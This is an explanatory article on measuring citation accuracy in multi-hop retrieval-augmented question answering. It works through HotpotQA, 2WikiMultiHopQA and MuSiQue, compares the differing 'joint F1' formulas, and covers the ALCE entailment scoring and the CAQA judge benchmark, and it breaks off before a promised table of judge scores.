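# Citation accuracy in multi-hop retrieval-augmented answers: how correct answers and correct sources come apart

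## Multi-hop questions, retrieved passages and citations

A multi-hop question can be answered only by combining facts from two or more passages of text. Language models now use a search step to answer such questions, and many of them attach citations so that readers can check the answer against its sources. Citation accuracy is the extent to which those citations point to the passages that establish the answer. A model can get the answer right without citing the right passages, and vice versa.

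Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual name for answering questions with a search step. A retriever, a program that searches a document collection or the web, fetches passages that look relevant to the question. A generator, usually a large language model, then uses the question and passages to write the answer. The passages supply facts beyond the model's parametric memory, which is what it retained from training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of the processes inside a model that produce citations, describes inline citations as a way to make the output easier to verify and so earn the user's trust.

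Some systems cite passages with a numbered marker after each sentence, while others list the titles of the supporting passages after the answer. In both cases, the citation links a statement to one or more passages.

### The Floris de Voogd question

*Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a model chains two passages with the question "Who is the maternal grandfather of Floris de Voogd?" Floris was a thirteenth-century nobleman who served as guardian of the county of Holland. The passage on him gives his parents as Floris IV, Count of Holland, and Matilda of Brabant. The passage on Matilda gives her parents as Henry I, Duke of Brabant, and Mathilde of Flanders. The model needs both passages to conclude that Floris's maternal grandfather is Henry I.

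A hop is one step of reasoning that needs its own fact, usually from its own passage. This question has two. Researchers define hops differently. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, point out that some count a move between documents as a hop, and others a move between sections of one long document. Knowing that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather is also a kind of step. Mavi and colleagues say such commonsense steps could count as hops, but leave them out for simplicity.

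Their formal definition starts from a question q and a set C of available passages. An answer a is a valid multi-hop answer if there is a set P of k passages such that

P ⊆ C, k > 1, and P ⊨ (a answers q).

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, so if everything in P is true, a must answer q. A reasoning chain is an ordering of the passages in P in which each one supplies what the next step needs. If no such P exists, the correct output is that the question is unanswerable from C.

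More than one set of passages can meet the definition, since a sufficient pair is still sufficient after an irrelevant passage is added. A gold passage is one that the dataset marks as needed to derive the answer, and here both passages are gold. A distractor is a passage that the model receives but does not need. A plausible distractor for this question would be an article on Floris V, Count of Holland, who has nearly the same name, belongs to the same family and was for a time the ward of Floris de Voogd.

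Gold labels are a convention and don't mark every passage that could support a hop. An article on Henry I that listed his children would establish the second hop as well as the article on Matilda, and *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) found that passages without the gold label sometimes contain a fact needed for a hop.

The two gold passages also differ in a way that matters for citation. The passage on Matilda, at the end of the chain, contains the words of the final answer, "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", so it is the answer-bearing passage. The passage on Floris is an upstream passage, which supplies an earlier link and does not contain the answer. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction with a string test, calling a gold paragraph answer-bearing if the answer occurs in it and "bridge-only" if not. (Matilda is the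 bridge here, the entity that connects the two passages.) The upstream passage resembles the question because both name Floris, while the answer-bearing passage resembles the answer and has as its title a name that does not appear in the question.

### Right and wrong answers, complete and incomplete citations

An answer can be right or wrong, and its citations can include all the gold passages or leave some out. That makes four outcomes.

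| | Both gold passages cited | A gold passage missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", citing the passages on Floris and Matilda | "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", citing only the passage on Matilda (citation failure) |
| **Answer wrong** | "Mathilde of Flanders", citing the passages on Floris and Matilda (response failure) | "Floris IV, Count of Holland", citing only the passage on Floris (response failure) |

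Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) name the two failures in *Citation Failure*. Citation failure means that the answer is right but the cited passages do not fully support it. Response failure means that the answer is wrong, so no citation could support it. They argue that earlier work did not separate the two, and the objection seems fair. A model that answers "Floris IV" has misread the question or failed to connect the facts, and better citations would not correct its answer. A model that answers "Henry I" but leaves out the passage on Floris has reached the right answer without citing all the evidence for it.

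The bottom-left cell covers wrong answers with complete citations. Citations are complete when they include every passage that the correct answer depends on, so a model can cite them all and still draw the wrong conclusion, perhaps by picking Matilda's mother instead of her father. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe this outcome and give it as a reason to measure answers and citations separately. They also suggest that some of these cases come from the scoring, since a correct answer in an unexpected wording can fail a string comparison with the reference answer.

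A model can also cite too many passages. If it cited every passage in its input, it would never omit a gold one, but its citations would be nearly useless to anyone who wanted to check them. This is not a citation failure under the definition above, because the cited passages do support the answer, but measures of citation quality penalise it.

### What the reader can check

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call citations the part of a RAG answer that a careful reader actually checks. Suppose such a reader receives the answer "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" with a citation only to the passage on Matilda. The reader learns from the passage that Matilda was Henry's daughter, but the lines that Huang and colleagues quote from it contain nothing about Floris de Voogd. The reader has now checked the only cited source and still does not know whether Henry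 was Floris's grandfather. According to Buchmann and Gurevych, the reader must then either search for more sources or discard a helpful answer.

A worse problem is that the reader cannot tell this case from an error. The other Floris, Floris V, was the son of Elisabeth of Brunswick-Lüneburg, and Matilda was his father's mother. If someone asks for the maternal grandfather of Floris V, a model that confuses the two men might answer "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cite the passage on Matilda. That answer is wrong, but the answer and citation are word for word the same as in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, the reader needs a passage that names the mother of the Floris in question, which the incomplete citation leaves out. A researcher can check the first answer against the dataset's reference answer and see that it was right, but the reader has only the citations.

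*Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) reports interviews with people who work with the scientific literature on drug development. Several participants found it difficult to judge whether an AI summary was accurate when its claims weren't linked to source passages. One said the important part of the job was checking whether the model's claims match the publications. The interviews were about missing links in general, not multi-hop questions, but readers face the same difficulty with at least one hop when a multi-hop answer is incompletely cited.

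All of this concerns citation support, which is whether the cited passages together establish the statement. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on those passages when it produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that can already answer "Berlin" from its training may look for a passage that agrees and cite it, and its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the passage. A model that identified Floris's grandfather from its training could likewise attach both gold passages afterwards, and its citations would fully support the answer without being faithful.

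### HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue

Research on the subject leans heavily on three public datasets, all of which draw on English Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Hops | Passages supplied with each question | Evidence marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 10, of which 2 are gold | Sentence |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 or 4 | 10, of which 2 or 4 are gold | Sentence, plus a list of facts |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 20, of which 2 to 4 are gold | Passage |

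Yang, Qi and colleagues built the HotpotQA dataset (*HOTPOTQA*, 2018) by pairing Wikipedia articles, mostly by following a hyperlink from the opening paragraph of one to another. They showed both opening paragraphs to a crowdworker, who wrote a question that needed the two together and marked the sentences that determine the answer. To find distractor paragraphs, they ran a word-matching search with the question as the query, so the distractors tend to share the question's vocabulary. They then shuffled the distractors with the two original paragraphs, ten in all. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the model has to find its evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

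Besides chains like the one about Floris, HotpotQA contains comparison questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. A reader needs a passage on each band to answer, but neither passage is likely to give the answer, "no", by itself. The distinction between answer-bearing and upstream passages therefore applies to chains but not to yes-or-no comparisons.

The questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA come from templates. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, combined Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For some questions they joined two triples by a logical rule, and one of their rules is the Floris question in general form:

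mother(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ maternal grandfather(a, c).

Huang and colleagues label their example as a MuSiQue question, but it matches this rule and the accompanying template ("Who is the … of …?") so closely that 2WikiMultiHopQA is the more likely source. For each chain, Ho and colleagues required the first passage to mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the second to contain the answer. The four-hop questions combine a chain with a comparison. For instance, to decide which of two films has the older director, a model needs a passage on each film and a passage on each director. The dataset marks the supporting sentences and also lists the triples that form the reasoning path.

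Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the multi-hop questions in *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions in existing datasets. They joined two questions when the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other, and repeated the step to reach three and four hops. One four-hop question asks when Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman's mother died, and identifies the woman only as the person who brought the Louis XVI style to the court. Answering it requires identifying the woman as Marie Antoinette, her mother as Maria Theresa, the city as Vienna and the year as 1805. Three of the four gold passages support the steps that come before the final answer.

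Trivedi and colleagues designed the dataset, including its distractors, to block shortcuts that let a model reach the answer without following the whole chain. To find distractors, they deleted the intermediate answers from the single-hop questions and used the remaining text to search the gold passages for other single-hop questions. The distractors therefore look much like real evidence. A second version of the dataset pairs each question with an unanswerable variant whose passages lack the answer to one of the hops.

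MuSiQue marks whole passages, so experiments that cover all three datasets tend to use only passage-level comparisons, without the sentence marks in the other two. Trivedi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both did this. A citation can then count as correct even though the reader still has to find the relevant sentence in the passage.

The fixed sets of ten or twenty passages stand in for search results. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (2025) treats them as the output of a first-stage retriever, which quickly gathers candidates for closer reading. Real retrievers miss some relevant passages, and Huang and colleagues list the assumption that every gold passage is present as a limitation of their experiments. But the assumption is useful for studying citations. When a model answers "Henry I" from one of these sets without citing the passage on Floris,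 the retriever did not cause the omission, because the passage was in the model's input.

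## How answer F1, citation F1 and joint F1 are calculated

Each question in these datasets has a reference answer and a list of gold passages or sentences, so a program can score a model's answer and citations against them. Suppose a model answers the Floris question with "Henry I" and cites only the passage on Matilda of Brabant. The reference answer is "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", so the model named the right man in fewer words, but it did not cite the gold passage on Floris.

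### Exact match and answer F1

Exact match is 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. To keep differences in capitalisation or punctuation from counting as errors, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, the scoring script for HotpotQA, converts both strings to lower case and removes punctuation, the words "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. The reference becomes "henry i duke of brabant" and the model's answer becomes "henry i", so exact match is 0.

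Answer F1 gives credit for overlap. Let w be the number of words the two normalised strings share (a repeated word counts as often as it occurs in both), p the number of words in the model's answer, and r the number in the reference. Then

P(ans) = w / p

R(ans) = w / r

F1(ans) = 2 × P(ans) × R(ans) / (P(ans) + R(ans)).

Precision, P, is the share of the model's words that are in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. If the strings share no words, all three are 0. In the example, w = 2, p = 2 and r = 5, so precision is 1, recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.571.

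Word order doesn't affect F1, so "Duke of Brabant, Henry I" would score 1 on F1 and 0 on exact match. Normalisation deletes the word "a", which turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". It also deletes hyphens without replacing them with spaces, so "Jean-Paul" becomes "jeanpaul" and shares no word with "Jean Paul".

The script sets F1 to 0 if either the predicted or the reference answer is just "yes" or "no" and the other is different. A reply of "No, they are not" therefore scores 0 when the reference is "no", so anyone scoring a model that answers in full sentences has to extract the short answer first.

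### Citation precision, recall and F1

Citations form a set, so the scorer compares sets instead of strings. Write C for the set of passages the model cites and G for the set of gold passages. Then

P(cit) = |C ∩ G| / |C|

R(cit) = |C ∩ G| / |G|,

where the bars mean "the number of passages in", and citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the example C contains one passage, which is gold, and G contains two. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and citation F1 is 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.

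Citing extra passages lowers citation F1 by reducing precision. If the model cited all ten passages in a HotpotQA input, two of which are gold, recall would be 1 but precision would be 0.2, giving an F1 of 0.333. If it cited both gold passages and one distractor, recall would still be 1, precision would be 0.667 and F1 would be 0.8.

The result depends on what counts as one citation. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers questions about European financial regulation, uses the same set formulas at two levels. At one level, a citation is correct if it names the right regulation; at the other, it must also name the right article of that regulation. HotpotQA's script scores individual sentences, each identified by its article's title and its position in that article. Huang and colleagues score whole passages.

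An example from Yang and colleagues shows how much passage-level and sentence-level citation F1 can differ. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the crowdworker marked five supporting sentences across two paragraphs. Three of them are enough to answer the question: one names Malfunkshun and its only album, one says its lead singer, Andrew Wood, later joined Mother Love Bone, and one says Wood died days before "Apple" was due out. A model that cites only those three sentences has a passage-level citation F1 of 1. At the sentence level, its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/5, so its F1 is 0.75.

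### Per-question joint F1 and joint exact match

Average answer F1 and average citation F1 do not show whether the good answers and the good citations belong to the same questions. Yang and colleagues introduced a joint score in the HotpotQA paper to measure the two together. For each question, they multiply the two precisions and the two recalls, and take the harmonic mean of the products:

P(joint) = P(ans) × P(cit)

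R(joint) = R(ans) × R(cit)

Joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint)).

They then average the scores over all questions. For "Henry I" with a citation to Matilda, joint precision is 1 × 1 = 1 and joint recall is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Joint F1 is 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.333, compared with an answer F1 of 0.571 and a citation F1 of 0.667. It is lower than both because the answer and the citations are each incomplete, and joint recall multiplies their recall scores.

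Joint exact match is the product of two scores that are each 0 or 1, so it is 1 only if the normalised answer equals the reference and the cited set equals the gold set. In this example, it is 0.

Precision and recall never exceed 1, so multiplying by them can't raise a score. A question's joint F1 is therefore never higher than its answer F1 or citation F1, and the average joint F1 is never higher than the average of either. On the development set, Yang and colleagues' baseline model had an answer F1 of 58.28, a supporting-sentence F1 of 66.66 and a joint F1 of 40.86 (these scores are usually multiplied by 100).

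Its joint exact match was 11.56, against 44.44 for answers alone and 21.95 for sentences alone. About a quarter of its exactly right answers came with exactly the right sentences. If getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the sentences right, joint exact match would have been about 9.8, so the two coincided slightly more often than by chance.

People also score below 100 on these metrics. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 questions, had at least three more crowdworkers answer each one and choose supporting sentences, and scored the original worker's response against the new response that matched it best. The original workers had a joint F1 of 82.55 and a joint exact match of 52.30. Agreement was lower on the supporting sentences than on the answers, and they suggest this may be because choosing sentences is more subjective. A system with a joint exact match of 50 on HotpotQA may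 therefore be about as good as a careful person.

### The third factor in 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho and colleagues kept this construction for 2WikiMultiHopQA and added a factor. Their task also requires the model to write out the triples of the reasoning path. For the Floris question the path would be (Floris de Voogd, mother, Matilda of Brabant) and (Matilda of Brabant, father, Henry I, Duke of Brabant). The scorer calculates precision and recall over the triples as well, and

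P(joint) = P(ans) × P(sup) × P(evi)

R(joint) = R(ans) × R(sup) × R(evi),

where "sup" stands for supporting sentences and "evi" for evidence triples. If the model in the example also produced only the second triple, and each gold passage held one supporting sentence, joint recall would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. Joint F1 would fall from 0.333 to 0.182.

On real systems, adding a third factor can lower joint F1 much more. Ho and colleagues ran the HotpotQA baseline on their dataset and got a two-factor joint F1 of 26.76. Their own baseline, which adds a component that writes triples to the same design, had similar answer and sentence scores, but its triple F1 of 14.94 brought its three-factor joint F1 down to 5.41. A reader who didn't know about the extra factor would think the second model was far worse, although the two are about equally good at the tasks they share.

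Part of the low triple score may come from alternative names, because the original gold triples give each entity one name and a person in Wikidata can have several. Human annotators averaged 92.63 on supporting sentences but 75.63 on triples, and Ho and colleagues conjecture that alternative names are the main reason for the difference. They later released entity identifiers and a list of aliases for the scorer to use.

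### Joint F1 of averages

Huang and colleagues also report a "joint F1" as their primary metric. They say it captures both answer and citation correctness but give no formula. It can't be the HotpotQA score, which is calculated per question and so can't average more than the average citation F1. Their untrained baseline on HotpotQA has an average answer F1 of 60.65, an average citation F1 of 36.47 and a joint F1 of 45.55.

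What does fit is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

2 × 60.65 × 36.47 / (60.65 + 36.47) = 45.55.

The same calculation reproduces, to within 0.01, all eighteen joint scores in their main results for inputs with distractors. Yang and colleagues combine the answer and citation scores for each question and then average the results, while Huang and colleagues average each score over all questions and then combine the two averages. On the Floris example alone, each average is the score on one question, and the harmonic mean of 0.571 and 0.667 is 0.615.

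Another variant multiplies the two F1 scores for each question directly, rather than working from precision and recall. Rhodes and Kang (2026) define joint F1 this way in *Compiled Memory*, a study of automatically rewritten prompts, as does *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025). With this definition, the Floris example scores 0.571 × 0.667 = 0.381.

| Score published as "joint F1" | Order of calculation | Floris example |
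|---|---|---|
| Per-question joint F1 (Yang and colleagues) | Multiply precisions and recalls for each question, take the harmonic mean, then average | 0.333 |
| Per-question product of F1 scores (Rhodes and Kang) | Multiply answer F1 by citation F1 for each question, then average | 0.381 |
| Joint F1 of averages (Huang and colleagues) | Average answer F1 and citation F1 separately, then take the harmonic mean | 0.615 |

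The two per-question versions usually stay close, and are identical when every answer and every set of citations is either perfect or worthless. The joint F1 of averages can be far from both. Rhodes and Kang report that the model GPT-4o, with an ordinary prompt, had a joint F1 of 48.64 on HotpotQA. Next to the 45.55 from Huang and colleagues' baseline, a model with seven billion parameters, that looks like a small lead. But GPT-4o's average answer F1 was 78.07 and its average supporting-sentence F1 was 60.01, and the harmonic mean of those is 67.9. Most of the lead disappears because the papers calculate joint F1 differently. (Even 67.9 against 45.55 isn't a clean comparison, since one paper scores sentences and the other passages.)

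### Two systems with the same averages

In this example, two systems answer the same 100 questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every answer and every set of citations scores either 1 or 0.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1–50 | Answer right, citations right | Answer right, citations wrong |
| Questions 51–100 | Answer wrong, citations wrong | Answer wrong, citations right |
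| Average answer F1 | 50 | 50 |
| Average citation F1 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint F1 of averages | 50 | 50 |
| Per-question joint F1 | 50 | 0 |

System A gives its users fifty correct answers that they can check, while System B gives them none. The joint F1 of averages is still 50 for both, because it uses only average answer F1 and average citation F1, which are the same for the two systems.

System B's 50 comes entirely from combining the answer score on one question with the citation score on another. The numerator of the harmonic mean contains the product of the two averages, and expanding that product multiplies every question's answer score by every question's citation score. When both scores come from the same question, System B's product is always 0.

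The two scores can also rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose System C answers questions 1 to 60 correctly and cites correctly on questions 41 to 100. Its average answer and citation scores are both 60, so its joint F1 of averages is 60, compared with 50 for System A. But it gets both parts right only on questions 41 to 60, so its per-question score is 20, compared with 50 for System A.

Real systems are unlikely to be as extreme as System B, since a model that has found the right passages is more likely to answer correctly. But published averages are still consistent with a wide range of joint scores. In Huang and colleagues' main results for inputs with distractors, the best system on HotpotQA averages 68.87 on answer F1 and 81.64 on citation F1. If every item were wholly right or wholly wrong, as in the table, its per-question joint F1 could be anywhere from 50.5 to 68.9. They report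 74.72, which is above that range.

A similar confusion exists in scoring classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different calculations. Some calculate an F1 for each class and average those scores. Others average precision and recall over the classes and take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst proved that the second result is never lower than the first, that the gap can reach 0.5, and that the two can rank classifiers differently. They recommended averaging the per-class F1 scores and said researchers should at least state which formula they use. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) found both formulas still in use and points out that the second cannot be broken down by class.

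For the same reason, the joint F1 of averages can't be broken down into a score for each question, which makes statistical testing harder. Rhodes and Kang had a joint score for each of 3,000 paired results, so they could run an ordinary paired test on the difference between two prompts. With only the joint F1 of averages, a researcher would have to resample the questions and recalculate the score each time.

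The HotpotQA script calculates joint F1 for each question before averaging, so the average joint F1 it prints is not the harmonic mean of the average joint precision and average joint recall. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) reports a joint precision of 53.33, a joint recall of 57.92 and a joint F1 of 52.51 for one HotpotQA model. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 55.5.

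### Partial credit for wrong answers

Per-question scoring does not correct errors in the underlying comparisons. Word overlap is a crude test of whether an answer is right. Suppose the reference answer is "Henry I, Duke of Brabant". A model that answers "Henry II, Duke of Brabant" has named the wrong duke, but four of its five words are in the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. The correct answer "Henry I" has an F1 of only 0.571 because it leaves out three of the reference's five words.

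The wrong answer still scores higher, 0.8 to 0.571, when both models cite exactly the two gold passages, because joint F1 then equals answer F1. Even an answer with nothing relevant in it can score above zero. "Mathilde of Flanders" gets an F1 of 0.25 because it shares the word "of" with the reference.

Huang and colleagues looked separately at questions that their untrained model could not answer. Answer F1 on these questions was unexpectedly lower without distractors than with them, which they attributed to partial credit for incorrect answers. When they used exact match instead of F1, the gains on these questions shrank and the two conditions looked more alike. To decide whether a prediction was correct, rather than to score it, they required an F1 of 1.

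Exact match has the opposite fault, since it gives "Henry I" the same 0 as "Henry II, Duke of Brabant". Reporting both exact match and answer F1 makes sense.

*CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions in three jurisdictions, largely avoids the issue because the model chooses between legal conclusions instead of writing a name. For each question, its "Grounded Joint" score combines the correctness of the conclusion with the F1 of the cited legal sources. A score like this would need a more reliable judge of correctness to work for free-text answers.

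### Valid citations without a gold label

Citation F1 has a comparable weakness, in that it gives a useful citation without a gold label the same score as an irrelevant one. For example, the supplied passages might include an article on Henry I that lists his children but has no gold label. A model that answers correctly and cites the articles on Floris and Henry I has given the reader everything needed to check the answer. But only one of its two citations is gold, and it has cited only one of the two gold passages, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, the same as if it had cited an article about a bridge in Belgium instead of the one on Henry I.

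The penalty is smaller if the model cites the extra article as well as the two gold ones. Precision drops to 0.667, recall stays at 1 and F1 is 0.8, although exact match on the citations is 0. These scores are the same whether the extra source is useful or irrelevant. Telling the two apart requires judging what the passages say, as methods that score citations without gold labels do.

Gold-based scores also give every gold passage equal weight. A fully correct answer gets a joint F1 of 0.667 whether it cites only the passage on Floris or only the passage on Matilda. But the reader is missing different information in each case, because the passage on Floris doesn't contain the answer and the passage on Matilda doesn't connect it to Floris.

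Schuff and colleagues criticise joint F1 using a HotpotQA output that gives the right answer and cites one gold sentence and one irrelevant one, but omits the gold sentence that contains the answer. Its joint F1 is 0.5, yet they argue that the explanation is of no value to a user. They also object that when a model gives a wrong answer and cites the sentence that led to it, both the answer and the citation may score 0, even though the citation shows the user what went wrong.

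They also built a model that predicts which sentences are relevant and then answers from those alone. The share of its answers that lay outside its own cited sentences was 1.53%, down from 11.55% for the model they started from. Its joint F1 also fell, from 52.51 to 50.71, which is understandable because it answered somewhat less accurately (answer F1 fell from 63.76 to 59.99). But ranking by joint F1 would put it below the original, even though their models made it easier for people in their user study to judge whether an answer was correct. They found no earlier evidence linking joint F1 to how well users perform.

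### What a paper needs to report

The name "joint F1" does not identify a single formula, so a paper has to give its formula for its score to be comparable with another paper's. It also has to specify whether a citation is a sentence or a passage, and whether the score has a third factor such as evidence triples. Both papers must also use the same gold labels and give the model the same passages, since choosing from ten passages is easier than choosing from twenty.

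Smaller scoring decisions can also change the reported score. HotpotQA's script gives a question a joint score of 0 if the answer or the citations are missing, and still counts that question in the average. Excluding outputs that can't be parsed will give the same model a higher score. For the same reason, papers should state how they normalise text and any step they use to extract a short answer from a longer reply.

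A report of joint F1 should also include average answer F1 and average citation F1. If the joint score is higher than either average, it was not calculated with the HotpotQA formula. The averages also show whether answers or citations changed. Rhodes and Kang gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt containing lessons from another model's mistakes, and its joint F1 rose by 2.31 points. Its supporting-sentence F1 rose by 2.37 points, while its answer F1 rose by only 0.32, a difference too small to tell from chance. A reader who saw only the joint score could have concluded that the model had become better at answering.

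Models can also differ widely in answer accuracy but barely in how well they attribute sources. *DuSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models combine evidence from a conversation and a set of documents, found that GPT-5.1 scored 12.7 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini on answer accuracy but only 0.7 points higher on source attribution F1. These results support scoring answers and attributions separately.

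Separate averages are still not enough to tell System A from System B. Telling them apart requires a measure calculated question by question, such as per-question joint F1, joint exact match or citation recall on the correctly answered questions. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* directly measures the share of sufficiently correct answers that also come with sufficiently correct supporting sentences. With any reasonable cut-off, System A would score 100% on this measure and System B 0%. In a related count, *DuSE-Bench* reports that across four models, 82% to 89% of the responses with correct content left part of the required evidence uncited.

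## Checking whether cited passages support an answer

Calculating citation F1 requires gold passages, and a system that answers questions using the web has none. The other way to score citations is to read the cited passages and judge whether they establish the answer. People can do this, but it is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model instead.

### The ALCE method

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark whose citation scores later studies often reuse or adapt. ALCE splits an answer into sentences and treats each one as a statement with its own citations. It checks these citations with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), a task called natural language inference. Here the premise is the cited text and the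 hypothesis is the statement.

Write φ(X, s) = 1 if the judge finds that the passages X entail the statement s, and φ(X, s) = 0 if not. Let C be the set of passages cited for s. Citation recall for the statement is

R(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The judge reads all the cited passages joined into one text, so each passage can supply a different hop. The answer's recall is the average recall of its statements.

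Precision is scored citation by citation. A citation c is "irrelevant" if it does not support the statement alone and the other citations support it without c:

φ({c}, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

### Scoring a two-hop statement

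Take the statement "Floris de Voogd's maternal grandfather was Henry I, Duke of Brabant", and suppose the judge never makes a mistake. If the model cites the passages on Floris and Matilda, the two together entail the statement, so recall is 1. Neither passage entails it alone, so both are needed. Neither therefore counts as irrelevant, and precision is also 1.

If the model cites only the passage on Matilda, recall is 0. Precision is also 0, because a citation counts toward precision only when the statement has full support. The table compares these scores with citation F1 for several sets of citations. "Henry" stands for the article on Henry I that lists his children but has no gold label.

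| Passages cited | Citation F1 (gold labels) | ALCE recall | ALCE precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floris, Matilda | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Matilda | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Floris, Henry | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Floris, Matilda, an irrelevant article | 0.8 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Floris, Matilda, Henry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.333 |

Scoring against gold labels gives two-thirds credit to the answer that cites only Matilda, and less to the one that cites Floris and Henry. ALCE scores the second answer higher, and a reader who wanted to check the answer would also prefer its citations.

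The last row shows a flaw in the precision rule. Matilda's passage and Henry's both supply the second hop, so the statement is still supported if either one is removed. Neither supports the whole statement alone, so the rule counts both as irrelevant, even though the statement needs one of them. The answer then scores lower than it would if its third citation were to a useless passage. This problem doesn't arise with a one-hop statement, because each passage would support the statement by itself.

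Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalises citations that give partial support. They describe another rule, for human annotators, that avoids this by counting a partly supporting citation as precise if the full set of citations supports the statement and no single citation does. Automating that rule requires a model that can recognise partial support, but they knew of none, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

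### How wording changes the verdict

ALCE scores the sentence the model wrote, so two ways of giving the same answer can need different citations. "Matilda's father was Henry I" needs only the passage on Matilda. If the model cites that passage alone, recall and precision are both 1, even though the passage doesn't connect Matilda to Floris. If it also cites the passage on Floris, precision falls to 0.5, because the sentence doesn't need that passage. With gold labels, citing both passages gets the perfect score.

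A model could also write out the whole chain. It could write "Floris's mother was Matilda of Brabant", citing the passage on Floris, then "Matilda's father was Henry I", citing the passage on Matilda, and then "Floris's maternal grandfather was therefore Henry I", with no citation. A reader can check every step, but ALCE gives the last sentence a recall of 0 because it cites nothing, so the answer's average recall is 2/3. Repeating both citations after the last sentence would raise the average to 1.

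A bare answer such as "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" isn't a statement, so an evaluator has to combine it with the question before judging it. Combining the two seems safer for multi-hop questions in general, because the judge then has to check the claim the user asked about, and a model can't improve its score by asserting less.

### Agreement between ALCE and people

To test the method, Gao and colleagues had people check a sample of answers from two of their three datasets. ALCE agreed with the human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. It was weakest at detecting irrelevant citations. The annotators judged only 66.1% of the citations it flagged as irrelevant to be so, and Gao and colleagues attribute the errors to citations that partially support a statement.

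They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If two raters agree on a share p(o) of the items, and would agree on a share p(e) by chance given how often each uses each verdict, then

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e)).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Kappa between ALCE and the annotators was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

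The scores were less reliable when the judge had also chosen the answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the system kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one dataset this raised ALCE recall by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but recall as judged by people rose by only 4.6 points. Some of the improvement came from selecting answers that the judge had mistakenly scored too high.

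None of this shows that ALCE works on chained evidence. Its questions need long answers that draw on several sources, but Gao and colleagues say the benchmark doesn't cover multi-hop reasoning.

### Judges and chained evidence: the CAQA benchmark

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, tested LLM judges directly on chains of evidence. Their benchmark, CAQA, has 161,174 items, each with a question, an answer statement, cited text and a label for how well the text supports the answer.

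They built it from Freebase, a database of triples like Wikidata, and two existing sets of questions with matching database queries. They made many of the queries more complex, ran them to find the triples that prove each answer, and had ChatGPT turn the triples into short citations. This gave them the "supportive" items. For the other labels they edited the triples first:

- **Partially supportive:** they deleted part of the proof. For a chain, this meant one triple chosen at random.
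- **Contradictory:** they replaced the answer with another entity of the same type.
- **Irrelevant:** they used triples with a similar structure about other entities.

A partially supportive chain is therefore the same problem as the answer about Floris that cites only the passage on Matilda.

CAQA also labels each item by the reasoning it requires. "Single" items need one citation. "Union" items combine independent facts, such as the two universities that a politician attended. "Intersection" items need facts about the same entity, such as a person who designed two different computers. "Concatenation" items need facts linked in a chain. One example question is about the official languages of Mohammad Najibullah's country, and the answer cites one text that identifies him as president of Afghanistan and another that lists Afghanistan's languages as Pashto and Dari.

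The table shows micro-F1 scores for five judges. Micro-F1 equals accuracy if a judge gives every item exactly one of the four labels.

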